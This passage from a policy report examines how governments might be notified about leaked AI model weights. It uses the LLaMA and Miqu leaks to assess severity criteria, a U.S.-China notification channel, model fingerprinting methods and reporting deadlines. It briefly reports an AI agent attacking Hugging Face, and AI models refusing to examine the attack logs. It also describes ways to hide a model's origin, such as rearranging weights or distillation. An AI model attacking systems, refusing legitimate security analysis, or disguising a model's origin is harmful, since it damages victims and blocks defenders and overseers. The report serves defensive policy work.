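The next criterion concerns permanence, which the companion paper expresses as a number, *D*. It runs from 0, for harm that people can fully undo, to 1, for harm that they cannot undo at all. The authors put it into an estimate of overall impairment:

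*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ

Here *C* is the cost to each person or organization affected, *N* is how many there are, and *C*ᵣ is the cost of getting back to a workable state. If a developer can't regain control of a system, the framework sets *D* to 1 for the later stages of recovery, so every leaked model gets the highest possible value of *D*. But if *N* is zero, the first term is zero whatever the value of *D*. Permanence therefore only adds to existing harm, and neither leak had known victims.

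The formula is only background. For the first decision, officials would use a worst-case estimate of *D* alone, because it is risky to downgrade an incident before knowing whether the damage is permanent. That principle is sound when the harm is uncertain, but it would rate the leak of a toy model as severely as the leak of a dangerous one, so officials would still have to ask what the model can do.

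The remaining criterion, for near misses, requires a narrowly averted incident of level 4 or 5. Nobody averted anything in either case, and the proposal covers the hazards of weight exfiltration under the third criterion instead. Both leaks would therefore most likely be discarded.

Not alerting other governments seems right for Miqu, but an alert would have been better for LLaMA. The LLaMA leak exposed a weakness that other developers shared, which was that only a license kept distributed weights private. A short message to other governments in March 2023 might have reached companies that were about to distribute weights in the same way, as Mistral, founded the following month, went on to do. The framework could cover such cases by adding an alert for leaks that fail only the uplift condition.

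### A voluntary line between Washington and Beijing

A government could use the eight criteria to decide that a leak matters, but they don't cover whom to call. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Karson and Koh wrote for IAPS after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, makes provisional recommendations for a channel through which the two governments would notify each other of urgent AI incidents.

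Existing hotlines between the United States and China are slow and unreliable. The Defense Telephone Link between their militaries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. If American officials had asked for one on Monday, March 6, 2023, when Meta was requesting takedowns of LLaMA, they could have spoken to their Chinese counterparts on Wednesday at the earliest. They might not have got through at all, because China left the link dormant during that year's dispute over a Chinese balloon, which American forces had shot down about a month before LLaMA leaked. Calls on a separate hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and after an air collision near Hainan in 2001.

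Karson and Koh would have civilian agencies run the channel because they expect military institutions to be especially quick to break off contact in a political dispute. In the United States, the State Department could run it with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with leading AI developers. In China, the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which leads on AI regulation, could fill these roles.

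The channel would carry technical facts and impose no enforceable commitments. It would cover risks that both countries share, including malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors and "third-party theft". Clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state and arguments about who was responsible would go elsewhere. A three-tier framework would set when and how the governments use the channel, building on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. The proposal uses "notification" rather than "reporting" because the latter suggests a legal duty.

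Leaving out attribution works well for leaks. The person who posted LLaMA has never been publicly identified, and under these terms the American government could have described the files without naming a culprit or waiting for Meta to find one. It works less well for a secret theft, because a government that has just lost track of a powerful model may suspect the country it is supposed to notify, and has good reason to say nothing until it can rule that out.

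A related IAPS report, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommends a standing dialogue that would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The proposal is modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, an arrangement for talks between the two countries' armed forces about safety at sea. Its working groups would include industry representatives, which matters here because officials would know little about a leaked file unless its developer had told them. Karson and Koh accept that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but think that waiting for it to mature could take too long.

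### When stolen weights count as an incident

To show why the channel is needed, Karson and Koh give the example of non-state actors stealing a frontier model's weights, which then "proliferate uncontrollably across global networks". Apart from the theft, this fairly describes what happened to LLaMA. But their definition of an incident is much narrower, covering only a distinct event, such as the failure, misuse or compromise of an AI system, that endangers lives or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response".

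The definition requires only danger, unlike the harm-dependent triggers in the American state laws, so a theft could count as a "compromise" before anyone had used the model. But the danger must be to life or property, and it must call for a large and urgent response. The theft of a model that could find and exploit flaws in hospital and power-grid software would qualify on the first day, because governments would have to get thousands of systems patched before criminals learned to use it. The worldwide spread of a stolen model that could only write convincing spam would not be an incident, even though it would be just as uncontrollable.

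The example and the definition agree only if "frontier" already means dangerous, and the authors may have assumed this. Otherwise, officials would have to assess the model before using a channel whose main advantage is speed. This would be hardest when a leak is new and nobody has tested the model properly, as on the first weekend after LLaMA leaked.

LLaMA and Miqu both fall outside the definition. Neither leak endangered life, and it's hard to imagine a large-scale response to either. "Third-party theft" is also an awkward description, since the people who leaked the files apparently had permission to hold them. But the channel is voluntary, so a government could still send a message about a leak that doesn't meet the definition. Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel in working order, and the LLaMA leak would have been a suitable subject for one. American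 officials could have confirmed that the files were genuine, which Meta was still declining to tell reporters.

A numerical threshold would settle some of these cases faster. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests an international reference band of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, combined with demonstrated capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. It finds thresholds near the lower figure in South Korean rules and in a Chinese standards framework, so the two governments might be able to agree on one. LLaMA falls far below that band, and Miqu almost certainly does too.

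### A French company's leak

The proposed channel would include only the United States and China because they lead in frontier AI and because more parties would bring more competing agendas. It would exclude at least one country involved in the Miqu leak, since Mistral is French. The website that hosted the files is American, and the customer's country is not public.

France would have had no line to use, but it could have told the United States through ordinary diplomatic contacts. The United States could then have decided whether to tell China. American officials might also have learned of the upload from Hugging Face, but only Mistral could confirm that it was a leak. In either case, China would have received a second-hand account of another country's incident. If the United States had kept quiet, the proposal would have given neither France nor China any grounds for complaint.

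Gomez and colleagues call the general problem an enforcement mismatch, in which the authority that can see an incident may have no power to act on it. Miqu fits this description because France, the United States and the customer's country could each have dealt with only part of the leak. A line to Beijing would have helped them only if the customer was Chinese.

Under a two-state channel, an American notice about LLaMA would have gone to China but not to France, Britain or any other country where people were downloading the torrent. If the model were dangerous, those countries would need the warning just as much. Karson and Koh leave room for more members later. Until others join, the channel would mainly help prevent the two strongest AI powers from misreading each other, which is worthwhile but doesn't warn everyone a leak might affect.

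### What the two governments have agreed

The governments have announced three plans that bear on leaked weights, and have published almost no terms for any of them.

| Date (2026) | Announcement | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| May | The two countries will hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI | An agreement to talk |
| May | They will discuss a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | None apparent |
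| September | They will set up a channel for AI incidents | One sentence in China's list of outcomes |
| November | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still describes the channel as planned | None apparent |

The dialogue is the best documented. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from a research center at Tsinghua University, records that the US and Chinese heads of state agreed to launch it when they met in May. The protocol comes from Bessent, who said during the same visit that talks on it would probably begin within four to eight weeks. According to the OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, both countries were worried about non-governmental actors gaining access to advanced models but did not want to stifle innovation.

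A protocol of this kind would concern leaks more directly than any dialogue, since nearly everyone who downloaded LLaMA or Miqu was a non-state actor. But stopping thieves from passing on a model achieves little if a company in either country then releases an equally capable open-weight model, as companies in both have done. No published text shows whether the negotiators mean to address open-weight releases.

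The September channel is closer to what IAPS had recommended. IAPS's *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification*, a memo written in response, says the agreement is to establish a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. It recommends a standard text template, which would let officials send a first notice without arranging a call. A template would have worked for the LLaMA leak, where the basic facts were the file names and sizes, the date of the post, and whether the files were genuine.

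If the test is national security, the LLaMA and Miqu leaks would probably not meet it. The test also discourages disclosure, because the more a leak threatens American security, the more reluctant American officials will be to describe it to China, particularly if Chinese intelligence has not yet found the files. The channel is likely to be most useful once a leak is public, when officials can use it to confirm what happened and show that it was not a deliberate attack.

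In July 2026, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considered analyst Paul Triolo's suggestion that the dialogue could produce a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters including model theft and use by non-state actors. It concluded that this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase, and favored continuing ties between the two governments' technical experts. The governments' September announcement came sooner than that advice might suggest. But it contains no known red lines, and nothing published so far shows that it covers model theft, so Brookings may still prove right about the substance.

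Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* raises a more practical doubt. It lists nine American agencies and offices with a role in frontier AI, among them CAISI, the State Department, the Treasury and the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or risk-reduction talks with China. Responsibility in China is also divided, among regulators, ministries, the security services and the military. Leaders can endorse a dialogue without settling who is responsible. Karson and Koh try to settle this through their choice of hosts, but until both governments name an office, an American official who learned of a leak would not know which Chinese official to contact, or whether they were responsible for sending the message.

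## What the leaks show about detection, spread and deadlines

To warn others about leaked weights, a company or government has to know that a leak has occurred and which model it involves, and it helps to know who leaked it. For LLaMA and Miqu, different people learned these facts at different times, and neither leaker's name has become public.

### Three findings from different evidence

Meta was giving the LLaMA weights only to approved applicants, so the torrent had to be either a leak or a fake. Within about three days, Presser compared its files with files from Meta's own server and confirmed that it was a leak.

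Users soon guessed that Mistral had made Miqu, but only Mistral could say whether it had meant to publish the model. It answered that question three to five days after the files became public.

| Evidence | Did a leak occur? | Which model? | Who leaked it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal download link (LLaMA) | Yes, since Meta issued links only to approved applicants | Yes, since it fetched identical files from Meta | Points to one applicant, though someone else may have posted the files |
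| Watermark (Miqu) | Only if every marked copy was meant to stay private | Yes, for anyone able to read the mark | The customer at most, and only if each customer had its own mark |
| Users' comparisons | No | LLaMA: yes, by checksum. Miqu: a well-founded guess | No |

The download link was the best evidence in either leak, but a more careful leaker would have deleted it. A watermark doesn't depend on the leaker's carelessness, but the developer must add it before handing out the copy. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* that nobody can add a watermark to a model that has already leaked. An authority would usually also need the developer's help to read the watermark.

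Users' comparisons came early and cost the developers nothing, but comparing files or answers can't show whether the developer permitted the release. A first notice should therefore not have to include all three findings: whose model it is, whether its release was permitted, and who leaked it. If Meta had needed to name the leaker before reporting, it might still not have reported the leak.

### Identifying a model from its weights

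In January 2024, users mostly judged Miqu's origin by reading its answers. Researchers now have better ways to measure a model's fingerprint, and these work even if the developer never marked the model.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a tool that compares weights directly. From each large matrix of weights, it reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers, about half a million in all. The positions of the blocks depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool samples two models of the same shape in the same places. It then calculates how closely the two samples, *x* and *y*, point in the same direction:

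cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) ÷ (|*x*| |*y*|)

The result is close to 1 if one model derives from the other and close to 0 if their developers trained them independently. The tool combines this result with three other measures, such as how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, and reports a match only if the resulting probability is at least 90 percent. Checking a model with 7 billion parameters takes about two minutes and requires downloading 100 to 300 megabytes.

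Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose parents were documented, comparing each with eight candidates. It picked the right parent every time, and none of 107 pairings of unrelated models produced a false match. These results are good, but the test was small enough that the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3 percent, and most of the models were about a tenth of Miqu's size.

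The tool should work on Miqu's quantized files. It can read the format miqudev used, and Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on a copy of Mistral 7B compressed in the same way as Miqu's middle-sized file. The copy scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. At this precision or lower, the tool can't reliably distinguish a compressed copy from a lightly retrained one, but it still identifies the parent model.

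It can also work out what went into many merges. Most merging methods take a weighted average of the parents' weights, so a sample from the merged model is roughly the same average of samples from its parents:

*y* ≈ *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + …, where *α*₁ + *α*₂ + … = 1

The tool finds the shares *α* that fit best. For one merge of three models, the published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The user must supply a list of possible parents, and if the true parent is missing, the shares can be misleading.

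The method fails when someone changes the number of layers. Bin Adil and Aamir tried it on a model that had been expanded from 32 layers to 48, and the tool found no match. wolfram's 103-billion-parameter merge expanded Miqu by the same proportion, from 80 layers to 120. Since that kind of merge copies whole layers, an engineer could probably still match them one at a time.

Someone trying to hide a model's origin can also rearrange its weights without changing its answers, which defeats most of the tool's measures. Another method, distillation, is to train a different model on the leaked model's answers, which leaves nothing of the original in the new weights. Some users had wondered whether Miqu was distilled from Mistral Medium, and comparing the weights could have ruled that out.

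### The missing reference copy

Outsiders would have struggled to trace Miqu mainly because only Mistral and its customers had a copy to compare it with. The closest public model was Meta's Llama 2, so a fingerprint would have shown that Miqu came from Llama 2 but not who had retrained it.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested more than 110 pairs of models. They measured the overall size of the weights in each layer and scored how similarly it rose and fell from layer to layer in the two models. Pairs with a common base model scored at least 0.997, while pairs that were only from the same series scored at most 0.930. The score stayed at 1.000 after compression to four bits and after merging. It would therefore link Miqu firmly to Llama 2, but it would do the same for every other model made from Llama 2.

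Chen and colleagues have a finer measure that can separate such relatives, but compression interferes with it. Alibaba's official chat version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.823 against the base model, while a copy of the base model compressed to four bits scored 0.357. Rounding the weights therefore disturbed the measure more than Alibaba's retraining did. Miqu's two larger files averaged 4.8 and 5.7 bits per parameter, so they might have posed a milder version of the same problem.

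Mistral may not have needed a fingerprint. If miqudev uploaded the file exactly as the customer had received it, a checksum would have been enough. Other developers could lodge a fingerprint with an authority before sharing a model. The authority could then check a suspicious upload within minutes, even on a weekend when nobody at the company was available. A modelDNA fingerprint takes up about 1.5 megabytes and can't be used to run the model.

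### Identifying a model from its answers

Investigators may be able to question a model but not examine its weights, for example when someone runs a stolen copy as an online service. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, uses the fact that language models are bad at choosing randomly. When asked repeatedly for a random number between 1 and 100, one model always answered 42, while another mostly chose 47. Bruckner gave ten such tasks to 165 models in four languages, usually 30 times each, and compared how often each answer came up. The survey cost under $35 in total.

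The test rejected 7.3 percent of true matches and accepted 7.3 percent of false ones. This is useful for checking a particular suspicion, such as whether Miqu was the model behind Mistral Medium. It is much less useful for identifying an unknown model, because comparing that model with 164 wrong candidates would be expected to produce about 12 false matches. When Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbor, 59.5 percent of the assignments were correct, against 18.4 percent by chance.

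Heavy retraining can erase this kind of fingerprint. One documented descendant of Llama 3.3 answered more like Alibaba's Qwen models than like any Llama model. Quantization also affects the answers. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured this effect in *TokenPrint* by giving 32 models 250 prompts and comparing each model's most likely next words. Two models kept 82 and 85 percent of their similarity to the originals at four bits, and one of them kept 92 percent at eight. The most similar pair of different models scored 81 percent, so the four-bit copies were barely closer to their originals than two different models could be to each other. For five models with known parents, the true parent was always among the top two candidates but came first only once.

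In a method from Wu, Bai and colleagues, the developer takes a multiple-choice question that its model answers with, say, B, and searches for a string of text that makes the model switch to D. A copy or descendant will often switch too, while an unrelated model usually won't. With 20 such questions for each of four source models, a descendant outscored an unrelated model 98.6 percent of the time on average. The gap was small for Llama 3, whose descendants gave the expected answer to about nine questions, compared with about six for unrelated models. Only someone with the original weights can prepare the questions, and the questions have to stay secret.

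If Mistral had supplied a reference, the methods would probably have performed as follows on Miqu and its descendants:

| Copy | Comparing weights | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|
| miqudev's quantized files | Should work | Weaker, especially for the smallest file |
| 152334H's 16-bit conversion | Should work | Same as for the file it came from |
| MiquMaid, with further training | Should work | Probably, if the training was light |
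| Midnight-Miqu, a merge of about the same size | Should work, given a list of possible parents | Uncertain |
| wolfram's larger merges | Only layer by layer | Uncertain |

These methods also help track copies. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60 percent of models on Hugging Face don't document a parent, so the 102 derivatives listed on 152334H's page are probably an undercount.

### Four deadlines against the spread of copies

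The rules and proposals considered so far include deadlines of 24 hours (Ortega's proposal), 72 hours (New York and Illinois), 5 days (the European code) and 15 days (California). The table does not account for their different triggers and scope thresholds. For each leak, one column measures the deadlines from the earliest public sign that the developer knew (the closed download link for LLaMA, Mensch's post for Miqu), and the other measures them from the day of the first upload, as if the developer had known then.

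| Deadline | LLaMA, from March 5, 2023 | LLaMA, if Meta knew on March 2 | Miqu, from January 31, 2024 | Miqu, if Mistral knew on January 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | March 6: torrent, Presser's mirror, copies on Hugging Face | March 3: torrent, one day old | February 1: quantized files, 16-bit conversion, first further-trained version | January 27: smallest file, perhaps not yet public |
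| 72 hours | March 8: also running on gaming cards | March 5: torrent, mirror, copies on Hugging Face | February 3: at least the same | January 29: files linked from 4chan |
| 5 days | March 10: also llama.cpp, released that day | March 7: also running on gaming cards | February 5: at least the same | January 31: also the conversion and first further-trained version |
| 15 days | March 20: also Alpaca | March 17: also llama.cpp and Alpaca | February 15: at least the same | February 10: at least the same |

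If the deadlines had run from the public signs of a leak, every report would have come after the weights were copied. Even if Meta had known about the leak from the first minute, a 24-hour deadline would have been too long, because the slowest download Presser saw took less than a day. A report due on March 3 would still have come about 36 hours before Presser publicized the leaker's link, but Meta didn't need a government's help to close the link.

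Earlier knowledge could have made more difference for Miqu, because its files were at first on a single website. If Mistral had known on January 26, reports under the two shortest deadlines would have been due before 152334H published the 16-bit conversion that many derivatives depended on. A quick request to Hugging Face might then have kept the number of copies small, if Mistral had wanted that.

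For Miqu, the choice of starting event affects the reporting date more than most of the differences between the deadlines do. Counting from January 26 instead of January 31 makes the report due five days earlier, while shortening the deadline from five days to 24 hours makes it due only four days earlier. Defining "discovery" may therefore matter more than the number of hours a legislature allows.

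### What a late report can still do

The critics are right that notice would have come too late to stop people copying either model. This counts against a notification rule only if stopping the copying is its main purpose. The usual reply is that a late report can still warn others who are exposed, give defenders time to prepare, and keep people from misreading what happened.

The two leaks support the first of these purposes best. Even a report on March 20, 2023, the latest date in the table for LLaMA, would have left an authority more than 300 days to warn developers such as Mistral before miqudev's first upload. Mistral might not have heeded a warning, though, since the press had covered the LLaMA leak widely and the copy held by Mistral's customer leaked anyway.

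How much defenders can prepare depends on the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes measures that could still help after a dangerous model has spread. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and operators of computer networks can isolate infected systems and keep backups offline. However, the report finds little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against risks from AI. Defenders had little to prepare against LLaMA, except perhaps better spam filters, so neither leak really tests this purpose of notification.

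The LLaMA leak shows that there can be a gap between copying and widespread use. The weights were public by March 3, but until llama.cpp appeared on March 10, many people who had them lacked a convenient way to run them on an ordinary computer. A 72-hour deadline counted from March 5 would have required a report by March 8, two days before llama.cpp appeared. With a more dangerous model, a couple of days might be enough to fix the most exposed systems. The gap may be shorter now because software for running leaked models already exists.

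How much a report helps prevent misreading depends on what the developer has already said publicly. After Mensch's post, a report could have given the French government little new information about whether Miqu was a leak, but a report from Meta would have confirmed that the LLaMA files were genuine.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a stronger example, although it didn't involve leaked weights. According to DW, Hugging Face suspected from the attacking agent's sophistication that it came from a leading AI laboratory, but didn't know which one. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, relays a report that OpenAI took ten days to tell the company. Hugging Face had meanwhile analyzed the attack with a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, because Anthropic's models had refused to examine the logs. Ten days is a long time for a victim not to know who was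 behind an attack, especially one that might have come from a foreign state. A report from OpenAI could have ended that uncertainty sooner, though it wouldn't have undone any of the damage.

Security experts also see value in this kind of communication. *AI Security Priorities* asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and elsewhere to rank possible improvements to AI security. Sharing information and incident reports came second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI systems. It came sixth in cost-effectiveness, while plans for responding to incidents came third. These rankings are opinions, and nobody has yet shown that a notice about leaked weights prevented any harm. It makes sense that response plans ranked high, because a warning is of little use to an office that doesn't know how to respond.

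### Thefts that nobody posts online

The *International AI Safety Report* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of an AI model's weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks do not contradict this, because the report treats theft and leakage separately and both leakers had apparently received their copies with permission. Mensch described the Miqu incident only as a leak, though one could also call it theft from an employer.

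No confirmed theft of a leading model's weights appears to have become public since then either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did break in, but nobody has established that they took any weights.

A clean public record is weak evidence that no thefts have happened, because nobody knows how likely a theft is to become public. Suppose intruders had stolen weights five times. If each theft had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that all five would remain unknown would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If each had an 80 percent chance, it would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent.

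Quiet thefts are probably hard to discover, because nearly everything outsiders learned about LLaMA and Miqu depended on someone posting the files. Presser found the download link inside a public torrent. Users could compare Miqu with Mistral Medium only because anyone could run Miqu. An intelligence service or a rival company that stole a model would have strong reason to keep it private, since publishing it would alert the developer and give competitors the same advantage.

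Without a public file, most identification methods fail too. A watermark is useful only to someone who has the marked copy, and comparing weights requires access to them. If the thief sold access to the model, investigators could test its answers, though heavy retraining might disguise it. If the thief used the model only internally, investigators would have nothing to test, and the developer would have to find traces of the copying in its own logs or hear about it from someone else.

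If a theft is quiet, a deadline that runs from the developer's discovery might never start. Both companies soon knew what had happened in the two public leaks, so those cases draw attention to the deadline's length instead. A government might discover a quiet theft first, through its own spying, and the company would then need a warning. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that governments share classified intelligence about threats with AI laboratories, but the notification rules considered here mostly cover reports from companies to governments.
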